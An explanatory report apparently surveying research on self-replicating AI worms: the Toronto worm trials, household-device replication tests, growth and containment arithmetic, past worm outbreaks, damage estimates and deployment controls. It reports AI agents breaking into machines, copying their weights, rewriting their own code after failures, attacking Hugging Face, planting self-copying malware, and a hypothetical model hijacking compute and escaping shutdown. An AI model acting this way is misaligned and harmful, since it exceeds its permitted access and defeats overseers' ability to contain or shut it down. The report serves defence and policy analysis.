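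The researchers also tested flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm could look up public information about them while it was running. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%) on three machines with such flaws. For two of the three, the information included instructions for exploiting the flaw, so the result shows that the worm could apply published instructions to a new target. It doesn't show that the worm could discover flaws by itself, and Guan and colleagues confirm that it exploited only publicly known ones.

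Patching is therefore still useful against such a worm, particularly if companies do it quickly. A machine with no known flaws, no careless settings and no reused passwords would probably have been safe from this prototype. But the experiment can't show how much patching would slow the worm, because the researchers made sure every machine in FakeCorp could be broken into.

### Borrowed GPUs and ready-made tools

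During the main experiments, the worm's model ran on a shared pool of GPUs, not on FakeCorp's own machines, because the team had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several copies of the network at once. Five of FakeCorp's machines were supposed to contain GPUs. When the worm captured one of these, it started new copies of its software there but did not have to install the model.

The researchers tested that step separately on machines with real GPUs attached. In 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), the worm installed the model, got it answering requests, and started a new copy of itself. The worm can therefore spread through a network and can usually set up its model on a captured GPU, but none of the seven-day runs depended entirely on captured GPUs.

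Guan and colleagues argue that this does not inflate the number of machines the worm reached, because a copy that fails to set up a model can use one already running elsewhere. They accept that it may have made the worm faster, because a real worm would start with one GPU that the early copies would have to share.

Most of FakeCorp's machines had no GPU, but a copy of the worm on one of them could still attack neighbouring machines while sending its prompts to a model on another machine. In the accounting firm, an infected camera could carry the worm even though it could never run the model. The copy on the camera would stop making progress if it lost contact with every machine able to run the model.

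The worm also had help copying itself, because the model kept making mistakes when it prepared a new machine. The team built tools to do most of this preparation, and the model stepped in when a tool failed, for example because the machine used an unfamiliar version of Linux. The 88% success rate therefore measures the model and these tools together. The agents that Air and colleagues tested had only general-purpose harnesses, so the two studies' copying rates are not comparable. An attacker would need to build similar tools, but only once, since every copy of the worm would carry them.

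The worm changed its own code several times after an attempt failed. The researchers had expected that they could not trust anything inside the worm to contain it, so they used the underlying physical computers, which the worm could not reach, to keep the network isolated. They also checked each infection independently instead of relying on the worm's logs. An attacker might build a limit into a worm, such as a stop date or a list of countries to avoid, but that limit may not last if the worm can rewrite itself.

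### What the Toronto team held back

Guan and colleagues published their results but withheld the worm, the name of the model, and the details of the harness and its tools. The University of Toronto is setting up a process for qualified researchers to request access to the code for defensive work. The team plans to release the test network publicly so that others can test defences on it. Before publishing, the researchers told several Canadian government bodies what they had found.

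The researchers left some abilities out of the worm. It had no tools or instructions for hiding its activity, so it left clear traces that security software could look for. It also did not use accounts with AI companies or cloud providers, although a real worm might find login details for such accounts on the machines it infected.

FakeCorp also had no antivirus software, no active firewall, and no intrusion detection. Every machine could connect directly to every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. The worm didn't try to hide, so a well-run company would probably have noticed it during the week. A criminal's version would try to avoid detection, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would succeed.

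### Three experiments with household devices

The Toronto worm needed at least one good GPU. Zhou and Freeman studied whether a worm could work without one. They divided the problem into parts, and their main results come from three experiments that used different models and equipment.

| Experiment | What did the setting up | What ran on the devices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Android TV boxes | The researchers | A model with 26 billion parameters, split across the boxes | It worked, at 0.39 tokens per second |
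| Nine types of hardware | A model with 9 billion parameters | A different model, with 8 billion parameters | It worked on eight of the nine types |
| Eight emulated Android devices | GLM-5.2, running on a separate server | A model with 8 billion parameters | All eight devices in four of five trials |

No model installed a copy of itself in any of these experiments. The tests on TV boxes showed that cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model. The tests on nine types of hardware showed that a small model can get another small model running on unfamiliar equipment. The tests on emulated devices showed that a larger model can install a small one on machine after machine.

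Each TV box had 4 gigabytes of memory. Even at half a byte per parameter, the 26-billion-parameter model would need 13 gigabytes, so no single box could hold it. The researchers gave each box a small part of the model, and the boxes passed intermediate results along to produce each token. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news site, reports that the researchers set this up by hand and that all the boxes were on one local network.

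A botnet is a collection of infected devices that one operator controls. One called Kimwolf had more than two million devices at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. In groups of 15, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The same 华尔街见闻 article relays an estimate that they would produce 80,000 tokens per second, about as much as 40 H100 GPUs. At the speed the researchers measured, the total would be closer to 52,000. The real figure might be much lower, because few homes contain 15 of these boxes, and boxes in different homes would have to exchange results over the internet.

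A model small enough to run on a single cheap device is much less capable. Saxton put a model with one billion parameters on a small home computer, also with 4 gigabytes of memory, and gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but then reported switching on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. Such a model is unlikely to be able to navigate an unfamiliar network.

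Even experienced programmers often find it frustrating to get a model running on a new machine, because the software has to match the machine's processor, operating system and memory. The nine types of hardware included a Mac, a gaming PC and a small computer for hobbyists. A conventional worm can only handle the types of machine its author prepared it for, but a model that can read an error message and try something else may also cope with others.

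Small models also did better when each generation left notes for the next. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that their success rate on the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%. The models' weights did not change, so the improvement came from the notes. A worm that carried such notes could get better at spreading without further training.

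The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and isolated them behind a firewall. They placed a worm on one of them, and it had to find the others, copy its files to them, and get a working model running on each. GLM-5.2 directed the worm from a separate server because the emulated devices were too small to run it. The worm reached all eight devices in every trial except one, in which it reached seven. The other open-weight models tested could do some of the steps but did not complete the whole process.

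### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They based this on how quickly small open-weight models had improved before. The Dispute Index notes that they call the forecast a rough estimate.

There is some reason to think it is realistic. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter model had already broken into GPU servers and copied itself from one to the next. The Toronto results also suggest that a small model might reach GLM-5.2's level sooner with a better harness, even if the model did not improve. However, small models fail mainly when they must combine many steps, and their past progress on shorter tasks may not carry over to longer ones.

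However, the forecast is about passing a simplified test, in which the directing model runs on a separate server. A 30-billion-parameter model that passed would still be too large for a single TV box. To run without the server, it would have to be split across many devices, as in the experiment with the 15 boxes. At the speed of those boxes, writing 500 tokens would take about 21 minutes. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of responses from its model for each machine it attacked. A household worm might need fewer if its targets were unprotected, but it would still be very slow.

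Zhou and Freeman write that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after" small models reach GLM-5.2's level. The forecast will therefore come true if a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer completes the eight-device test by 31 December. It would be more worrying if such a model completed the test while running only on the devices it had infected.

### What Kurtzer's objections weaken

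Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, thinks Anthropic's experiments do not support its warning. In posts that Nolan quotes, Kurtzer says the researchers set the test up to succeed and that it still "failed to demonstrate the headline". He objects mainly that the target devices did not require a login, that the researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs, and that the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread. The Dispute Index reports similar criticism from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for when models become capable of this.

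The devices in the eight-device test had no login, so, as Zhou and Freeman acknowledge, the test provides almost no evidence about whether an AI model can break into household devices. The Toronto study provides better evidence because its worm had to find and exploit a weakness in each machine, although the researchers had planted those weaknesses.

Kurtzer's complaint about the launching software is the most damaging to the claim of self-replication, because a worm has to start its own copies on new machines without relying on someone else's software. Another problem with the eight-device test is that GLM-5.2 did all the reasoning on a separate server, while the model that spread was much smaller. If someone had switched off that server, the small models would have stayed on the devices, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they could have kept spreading. The test shows that GLM-5.2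 can install a small model on a series of unprotected devices, but not that either model can replicate itself.

The objection about explicit instructions is weaker against a study of capability, because an attacker could give a model the same instruction and the model would be just as able to carry it out. Anthropic did not claim that models try to spread without being told to, which is the claim the objection would defeat. Neither its study nor the Toronto study tested that, because in both, researchers built a system to spread and then released it.

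Anthropic's August experiment, in which agents with conflicting tasks planted self-copying malware without being asked to, is more relevant to motive. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, Anthropic designed the experiment to resemble behaviour it had already seen in real deployments. But the agents were trying to get rival programs out of their way, and Anthropic did not report that any agent tried to spread its own model.

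Kurtzer's objections concern logins, so they do not affect the other two household experiments, which tested whether a 26-billion-parameter model can run on 15 TV boxes and whether a small model can set up inference on unfamiliar hardware. These results are narrower than the headline claim, but they remove a reason for thinking that a household worm would be impossible.

### Leaving the test network

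Neither team released its worm onto the internet. Guan and colleagues say theirs has never run outside its isolated network, and the Anthropic test took place behind a firewall. A worm on the open internet would face several difficulties that these experiments left out.

Outside FakeCorp, the worm would have to search for vulnerable machines. Every machine in FakeCorp had a weakness, so examining one was never wasted effort. If only one machine in ten had a weakness the worm could exploit, it would spend most of its effort on machines it could not infect. A conventional worm can check a machine for a known flaw almost instantly, but an AI worm that has to reason about each target may spend hours on it.

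Machines that can run the model would also be harder to find. Five of FakeCorp's 33 machines (15%) were supposed to have a data-centre GPU. An ordinary accounting firm is unlikely to have any. The worm could spread to the firm's computers, but every copy there would rely on a GPU elsewhere, and the firm could cut the copies off by blocking the connection.

Household devices are easier targets in some respects. Kimwolf shows that conventional malware can infect millions of them, so the poor security assumed in Anthropic's test also exists in real devices. The file transfers would also be less conspicuous than the hundreds of gigabytes that the experts who spoke to Live Science had in mind. An 8-billion-parameter model can take up as little as 4 gigabytes, about the size of a film, and few people monitor what their television box downloads. But in these experiments so far, a model of that size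 has only been copied from machine to machine, while a larger model on a separate server controlled where it went.

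## How fast copies multiply and what stops them

An AI worm on the internet would lose copies as well as gain them, because owners would wipe infected machines, switch them off or throw them away. Epidemiologists capture this balance for a disease with the average number of people each patient infects. The equivalent for a worm is the average number of working copies each copy sets up before someone removes it. The population grows if this average is above one, but if it is below one, each generation is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out, even though some copies set up new ones.

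### From success rates to growth

Air and colleagues measured success rates that can be used in this calculation, though only against easy targets. In the third stage of their copying test, 6% of runs that did not end in a refusal produced a working copy. At that rate, a copy that makes one attempt leaves 0.06 successors on average. If every copy made 20 attempts, each would leave an average of 1.2 successors, and each generation would be a fifth larger than the last. A copy would need 17 attempts to slightly more than replace itself.

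Most runs in that stage ended in a refusal, however. If refusals count as failures, 6 of 421 runs (1.4%) produced a copy. At that rate, a copy that makes 20 attempts would produce just under 0.3 successors on average, and it would need about 70 attempts to replace itself. The higher rate is the better estimate for a worm whose author has fine-tuned the model not to refuse.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts would not be. A copy that arrives with a broken tool may fail twenty times for the same reason, while one that succeeds once will probably succeed again. The average number of successors per copy could still be 1.2, but a few copies would leave many and most would leave none.

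Luck matters at the start even if attempts are independent. A copy that makes twenty attempts, each with a 6% chance of success, has a 29% chance of leaving no successor. A line that starts from one copy dies out about two times in three, even though each copy leaves 1.2 successors on average. Releasing ten copies at once lowers the chance that every line dies out to about 2%.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, express the same balance as a rate. They call the chance that an attempt succeeds *q*, the average number of copies that a success adds *κ*, and the share of existing copies lost in the time one attempt takes *μ*. In that time, a population of *N* copies changes by about

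*N* × (*κq* − *μ*)

The population therefore grows only if *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ*. If each success adds one copy and 6% of attempts succeed, the population grows only if fewer than 6% of copies disappear in the time one attempt takes. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If every attempt takes an hour, then to stop the growth defenders would have to find and remove copies within about 17 hours on average. At a 1.4% success rate, they would have about three days.

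Companies usually take longer than that to detect an intrusion. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that put the median at ten days. In that time, a copy that made one attempt an hour would leave about 14 successors at the higher rate and three at the lower one. But this assumes an endless supply of targets as easy as the ones in the tests. If only one machine in a hundred were that easy and the rest were out of reach, the 14 successors would fall to 0.14. The supply of suitable machines could therefore determine whether copies spread, even if models become much better at copying themselves.

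### Copies that help one another

The assumption of independence could also fail because copies work together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pooled their discoveries on a message board, and copies of the Toronto worm shared passwords. Crawley and Tanaka try to capture this by letting the chance of success rise with the number of agents:

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*)

Here *p*₀ is the success rate that a laboratory measured with *N*₀ agents, and *β* measures how much extra agents help. The formula comes from treating a break-in as a search through many possible sequences of steps, which the agents divide among themselves. More agents can search deeper, but each extra level takes much more work than the last, so adding agents helps less and less.

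In one example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, and the population needs a 20% success rate to hold steady. With *β* set at 0.035, doubling the number of agents cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would correctly conclude that the group would die out, but a group of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow. Ecologists call this pattern the strong Allee effect, after an ecologist who found that goldfish survived longer in groups.

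Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory, and they chose the numbers to illustrate it. They assume that one joint success lets every member of the group add copies, and that defenders take as long to find each copy in a large group as in a small one. The second assumption is doubtful, since 463 copies that exchange messages would leave more traces than 16. Still, the theory shows a gap in testing. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16 agents.

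The same arithmetic applies when only text spreads between agents, not the models themselves. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats each agent session like a person who could catch a disease. A session can turn harmful by itself or after receiving text from another session, and it stays harmful until it recovers or someone contains it. Whether the harm spreads depends partly on how many other sessions each one passes work to. The study measures what happens at a single handoff but not how often sessions recover, so its results don't show whether a real system would be above or below the threshold.

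### What a doubling time means for defenders

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of a household worm to double over days. Suppose, for illustration, that it doubles every three days. After thirty days, one copy would become 1,024. Another thirty days would bring the total to about a million, if the worm could find that many machines.

Removing half of the copies after each doubling holds the number steady. Small differences around that half have large effects, as the following figures for a population of 1,000 show:

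| Share of copies that defenders remove every three days | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | About 1,000,000 |
| 25% | About 58,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 60% | About 110 |
| 75% | 1 |

As the worm spreads, the share of copies that must be removed stays the same, but the number of machines to clean grows. Holding the population at one copy means cleaning one machine every three days. Holding it at 1,000 copies means cleaning 1,000 machines in the same time, and those machines may belong to hundreds of owners in dozens of countries. Delaying the clean-up by a month makes it a thousand times larger.

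A worm can't keep doubling, because its copies increasingly reach machines it has already infected. Halstead and Righetti expect the growth of a worm like WannaCry to slow substantially once it has infected a third to a half of the vulnerable machines. For a worm that needs scarce hardware, such as data-centre GPUs, this slowdown could come early.

### How earlier outbreaks ended

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released one of the first internet worms in November 1988. It spread through flaws in common network software and by guessing passwords. It infected the same machines repeatedly, slowing them so badly that administrators could hardly miss it, and many disconnected their machines from the network. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within days. *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a post by the technology research firm Forrester,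 counts the worm among the disasters that showed the need for internet security norms and laws.

Large worm outbreaks were nevertheless common until about 2005, and individual hackers launched many of them. ILOVEYOU, which spread by email in 2000, infected about 50 million machines. Halstead and Righetti attribute the later decline to better security. Microsoft introduced email filtering in 2003, and by 2004 it was blocking more than 90% of unwanted mail. In 2004 the company also changed the default update setting in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. These measures reduced the number of machines that the next worm could reach, though they did not end any particular outbreak.

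WannaCry, which North Korea apparently released to raise money, spread much faster than the imaginary three-day worm. It doubled about every 1.2 hours and reached some 230,000 machines in seven hours. Before encrypting a machine's files, it checked a meaningless web address, and it did not encrypt them if the address led to a live page. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found this check and registered the address for a small fee, which stopped most of the damage. The security company Kryptos Logic claimed that this prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. Encryption continued more slowly, perhaps partly because some networks blocked the address, so copies of WannaCry on their machines could not reach the live page.

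Defenders cannot count on another kill switch, because nobody knows why WannaCry had one, and an AI worm that can change its own code might remove it. Disconnecting a machine would still stop the copy on it from spreading, even if that copy keeps running. Analyzing the worm's code would help less than it did in 1988, when every copy used the same few methods.

The criminals behind an older worm, Conficker, infected about 10 million machines starting in 2008 but drew so much attention that they never used the machines for a major attack, as Halstead and Righetti recount. Fear of arrest could restrain a person who launches an AI worm in the same way, but it would not restrain an agent that spreads on its own initiative.

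### What a destructive worm might cost

Halstead and Righetti try to estimate the cost of worms that people write with the help of AI. GovAI, a non-profit that studies how to govern advanced AI, published their report. They consider only worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which a person launches and which encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on many machines. They leave out worms that build botnets, steal secrets or change their own code. They also count only economic losses, so their total would not include a war or a death.

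They argue that the main obstacle for such attackers is developing an "elite exploit". It must work without any action by the victim, let the attacker run any program remotely with an administrator's powers, and succeed against more than 10 million systems. In their scenario, an open-weight AI model with no safeguards enables a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop one in three months of full-time work.

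To calculate the risk, they divide possible attackers into five groups, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each group they estimate the chance that it could launch such a worm and the chance that at least one member would want to. Multiplying the two gives *p*, the group's chance of attacking in a given year. The chance of at least one attack by anyone is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

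and multiplying this by the cost of an attack gives the expected damage.

Their estimates for individual professional hackers show why the exploit matters so much. They put the chance that someone in this group is willing to attack at 85%. Without further AI progress, they give such a hacker a 0.1% chance of developing an elite exploit and an 8% chance of managing the rest of the worm. Multiplying these gives an overall probability of about 1 in 15,000. If AI raised only the chance of developing the exploit, to 25%, the overall probability would be 1.7%, or about 1 in 59. If an attack cost $50 billion, this group alone would then account for about $850 million of expected damage a year.

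The method handles the size of each group poorly. Halstead and Righetti assume that everyone in a group is equally capable, and they write that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better. Their survey suggests there are 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers. If a quarter of them could develop elite exploits, a single probability for the whole group could greatly understate the chance that at least one of those thousands of people succeeds.

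The cost of an attack is hard to establish even for past worms. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on research by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up the losses that eight companies reported and estimated the effect on their customers. The total was $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars. A cruder calculation from a Ukrainian minister's statement gives only $2.6 billion. For WannaCry, Halstead and Righetti extrapolate from the English health service's losses to get about $1 billion, and treat $4 billion as an upper limit.

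A future worm could do more damage, because WannaCry had a kill switch and NotPetya targeted Ukraine. If WannaCry had kept doubling at the same rate for another twelve hours, it would have reached 248 million machines and, at the same cost per machine, done $2.2 trillion of damage. Halstead and Righetti reject that figure as too high, because owners would have disconnected machines and a company that has already shut down loses little more when the worm reaches its remaining computers. Guided by scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's, they estimate a rough upper limit of about $150 billion for a worm today.

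With these inputs, the model implies that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The survey asked about 2026 with and without the AI capability:

| Estimate for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
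|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, with the capability | 41% (3.5 times the baseline) | 15% (3 times the baseline) |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without the capability | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with the capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The increases are more credible than the totals. Worms of this kind have caused about $1 billion of damage a year on average since 2009, so the respondents' baselines are at least ten times that average. Halstead and Righetti find those baselines implausible and give more weight to their other estimates. Only 21 people answered one round of the survey and 17 the other, including four experts. Some respondents thought a given group of attackers was almost certainly unwilling, while others put the chance that it was willing above 60%.

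The survey also predates Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at writing exploits than earlier models. The median respondents expected the capability around 2030, which Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative. But when they finished the report, no exploit Anthropic had published met all the conditions for an elite exploit.

These estimates may not apply to a worm that hides and steals computing power. Such a worm would probably cost each victim much less than one that wipes every file, unless it also carried destructive code. But it might not need an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti accept that an attacker could instead combine many weaker exploits, or release a worm that changes its code to get past defences. They note that AI might make such worms possible sooner. The Toronto worm already combined ordinary weaknesses, so this approach, which their estimate leaves out,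 may be easier than using an elite exploit.

### Making attempts fail and removing copies sooner

Defenders can slow a worm by making more of its attempts fail or by shortening the life of each copy. Patching makes more attempts fail, but it is often slow. According to Halstead and Righetti, data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users took about 100 days to patch. But in 2021, when attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, owners patched 80% of servers within 10 days and more than 92% within 23.

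Attackers have become faster as well. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview produced demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first of them 31 minutes after the patch came out. Publishing a patch can therefore start a race between owners who install it and attackers who study it. AI also helps software companies find flaws and write patches, but it does less to get owners to install those patches. Halstead and Righetti expect a new, more capable model to raise the risk from worms for two weeks to three months after its release. The longer-term effect is less clear, because companies can use the same model to remove flaws from software before they sell it.

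Separating networks limits the damage from machines that nobody has patched. The accounting firm could put its cameras on a different network from its server, so a worm on a camera would have no direct path to the client files. The shipping company Maersk learned the value of separation in 2017, when NotPetya entered its network through a single computer in Ukraine that ran a local accounting program. The malware nearly wiped all of the company's data. A backup server in Ghana survived only because a power cut had taken it offline.

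Detection shortens the life of each copy. Older security software looked for known pieces of malicious code. This would be a poor way to find an AI worm, because the worm can vary how it spreads. In the tests by Air and colleagues, agents moved the weights in several different ways and set up each new machine differently. Newer software looks for unusual behaviour, such as one computer contacting many others in a short time. A worm has to do something like this to find targets, and it also has to move any weights it carries.

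A company may therefore detect an AI worm on its network sooner than the ten-day median for intrusions, which covers all kinds of intruders, including people who work carefully to avoid notice. But detection helps only if someone acts on the alerts. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and they let the test run continue.

If a copy runs on a rented GPU server, the company renting it out can suspend the account, preserve the evidence and search its other servers for similar activity. It cannot do this for a server in a customer's office or a television box in someone's home. An internet provider can warn the owner of such a device or block its connection, but it may see only encrypted traffic that looks like a large download.

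### Slow spread without a central switch

A worm that doubled every three days would give defenders far more time than WannaCry did. It would take a month to double ten times, which WannaCry did in about 12 hours. After 15 days there would be only 32 copies, few enough for investigators to contact each owner. This is a strong reason to expect that people could contain an early outbreak if they noticed it. WannaCry was easy to notice because it displayed a ransom demand on every screen, but a worm that spread only to gain computing time would benefit from going unnoticed.

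The lack of a central off switch matters most at the end of a clean-up, because one surviving copy can restart the spread. If copies double every three days, defenders who remove 75% of them after each doubling would cut 1,000 copies to about one in a month. If the defenders then stopped, and the remaining copy could still find vulnerable machines, it could grow back to about 1,000 in the following month. A neighbouring copy can also reinfect a wiped machine if its owner hasn't fixed the original weakness.

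An AI worm would survive most easily on the machines least useful to it, at least until small models improve. A cheap television box may stay infected for years because nobody checks it. The owner of a server with a good GPU is more likely to notice and remove the worm, because the owner pays for the electricity, often monitors the network and can restore the machine from a backup.

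## Why controls on deployment are not enough

Thousands of separate owners have to clean up after a worm. If the worm's copies depend on a developer's hosted model, the developer can respond faster by refusing their requests or switching the model off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out what a developer can do after discovering that a model it has released is dangerous. Its framework covers only hosted models, and it describes the same restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for open-weight models.

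### Five kinds of restriction

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible measures into five kinds:

1. Limits on users. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps the model available only to approved customers.
2. Limits on frequency. The developer caps how many requests a customer can send in an hour, or how many customers and applications can use the model at all.
3. Limits on capabilities. The developer filters out dangerous answers, reduces how much text the model can read at once, stops customers from fine-tuning the model, or tries to train a dangerous skill out of it.
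4. Limits on uses. The developer bans the model from high-stakes work, offers a narrower version built for one job, or stops the model from using outside tools such as a web browser.
5. Shutdown. The developer withdraws the model from the market, cuts the power to the computers that run it, or destroys it altogether.

A developer can combine these measures to suit the danger. If the accounting firm's invoice agent started guessing passwords on a neighbour's server, the developer could suspend the firm's account. The developer could also stop the model from issuing commands but still let it read invoices. Some restrictions can take effect automatically, while others require a person's decision.

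O'Brien and colleagues note that a common training method steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them.

### Shutting a model down in time

Nuclear power stations, stock exchanges and lifts all have emergency shutdowns, which stop a failing system before the fault becomes a disaster. Staff can shut down a hosted model without knowing which customer or request is causing the trouble, but shutdown also harms more customers than any other deployment control. Switching off the model behind the invoice agent would stop every other product that relies on that model, and in some industries the interruption could kill people.

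Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate longer before withdrawing a model that many other products use, especially if customers might move to a less cautious competitor. They recommend that developers and critical customers agree on backup systems in advance.

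In a hypothetical scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a user asks one copy of a hosted model to develop a universal antiviral drug. The copy concludes that it needs more computing power, so at one in the morning it starts replacing other customers' requests with parts of its own task. Complaints about odd answers soon reach a level that automatically restricts the model to a few essential customers, who still get answers about biology. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that someone or something has hacked the service, and the team's leader shuts the model down without waking the chief executive.

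Shutdown works in this scenario because every copy of the model runs on servers the developer controls. If a copy had sent its weights to a server outside the developer's control at two o'clock, shutting the model down at five would have cut off customers but left the escaped copy running.

People may react too slowly even when the developer controls everything. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers where human intervention would be too slow, and they count the theft of weights among the harms that nobody can reverse. A developer can stop such a theft only during the transfer, which could take as little as two hours even for a very large model. OpenAI took nine days to act after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

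O'Brien and colleagues also considered a scenario, hypothetical in 2023, in which a model copies itself to other devices and data centres as a worm does. They concluded that the developer would probably have no control over the escaped copies. They pointed out that the author of the 1988 Morris worm reportedly meant it mainly as a demonstration, and that developers experimenting with advanced models could cause a similar accident.

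### Which copies each control can reach

An AI system can spread as text, as an agent that relies on a hosted model, or as weights. The five controls differ greatly in how well they work against each:

| Control | Text that passes between applications | Agent that relies on a hosted model | Weights running on someone else's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Little use, because the infected applications belong to honest customers | Cut off every copy on a blocked account, until the agent gets another account | No effect |
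| Limits on frequency | Slow the spread | Slow the spread sharply if all the copies share an account | No effect |
| Limits on capabilities | Can block the worm through training or filters | Can block requests that look like hacking | Only earlier training still applies, and fine-tuning can undo it |
| Limits on uses | Can stop applications from sending messages without approval | Can stop the model from issuing commands | No effect |
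| Shutdown | Stops every application that uses the model, but leaves the text in storage | Stops every copy that uses the model | No effect on copies already made |

Narrow controls work better than drastic ones against a prompt worm. Blocking the accounts of infected assistants would harm the worm's victims. If the developer instead trains the model to ignore instructions in emails, the accounting firm can keep working. Shutting down the model would halt every infected assistant that uses it, but the worm's message would still be in their mailboxes when the service came back.

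An agent that relies on a hosted model is much easier for a provider to stop. Even a cap on requests can change how it spreads. Suppose the agent needs 300 answers from the model to take over one machine, which is plausible because the Toronto worm needed hundreds, and the provider allows each account 100 requests an hour. If all the copies share one account, together they can take over at most eight machines a day, so their number would grow steadily but could not keep doubling. If each copy opened its own account, the number could still double, but more slowly than without a cap. The cap therefore works best when the provider also controls who can open an account.

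The agent might switch to another company's model, so cutting it off everywhere requires the providers to cooperate. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure channels to warn one another about incidents, which would help them do this.

A copy of a model's weights on someone else's computer can run without the developer's service, so most deployment controls do not affect it. The exception is training the developer did before the model was copied, because the effects of that training are part of the weights. A model that has learned to refuse hacking requests will still tend to refuse them after it is copied, unless someone fine-tunes it.

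### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the model can leave the developer's control without anyone stealing the file or an agent breaking out of a sandbox. The developer can delete the weights from its page, but everyone who has downloaded them keeps a working copy. It also cannot close these people's accounts or limit their requests, because they do not use its service. Its only safeguards on these copies are the ones it trained into the weights, and anyone with the file can try to train them away.

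This would matter less if open-weight models were far behind hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time between each major open-weight release and the date when a publicly available hosted model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Several other leading open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out. The true gap may be longer, because companies may have reached those scores earlier with private models.

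The gap is somewhat wider in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, an Epoch AI newsletter, report that the best open-weight model in October was six to seven months behind the best hosted models. That model, GLM-5.3, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4, which installed working copies of Qwen in Air and colleagues' tests. However, some of the scores are based on only a few tests, and a similar score does not show that GLM-5.3 would be equally good at replication.

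These gaps give a rough idea of how long controls on a hosted model can delay wider access to a dangerous skill. If a hosted model develops a dangerous hacking skill and its developer restricts access perfectly, an open-weight model with similar skill may still appear about half a year later. The delay is useful because software companies and system owners can fix many flaws in a few months. But the hosted model's developer cannot extend it, since other companies decide when to publish their weights.

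The strongest open-weight models are harder to spread than smaller ones because fewer machines can run them. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights would need 14 of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that Air and colleagues used. A person who wants to launch a worm therefore has to choose between a more capable model and one that fits on many more machines.

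Open weights can also weaken the controls on a hosted model. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, someone leaks the weights of one company's model. People then use that model to devise attacks on the filters of a second company's more capable hosted model. The second company can't block the attacks fast enough and has to withdraw its model, while the leaked one stays in circulation.

### Agents that nobody has released

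Developers use their most capable models inside their own companies before offering them to customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Apollo Research, 2025) called this internal deployment, found that governance of it appeared to be absent, and named loss of control as one of two main threats. Controls that begin when customers get access come too late for an agent that escapes before then.

Internal use of AI agents has since become very large. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a later report from Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. At that scale, 30 unauthorised agents would be one in a thousand. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

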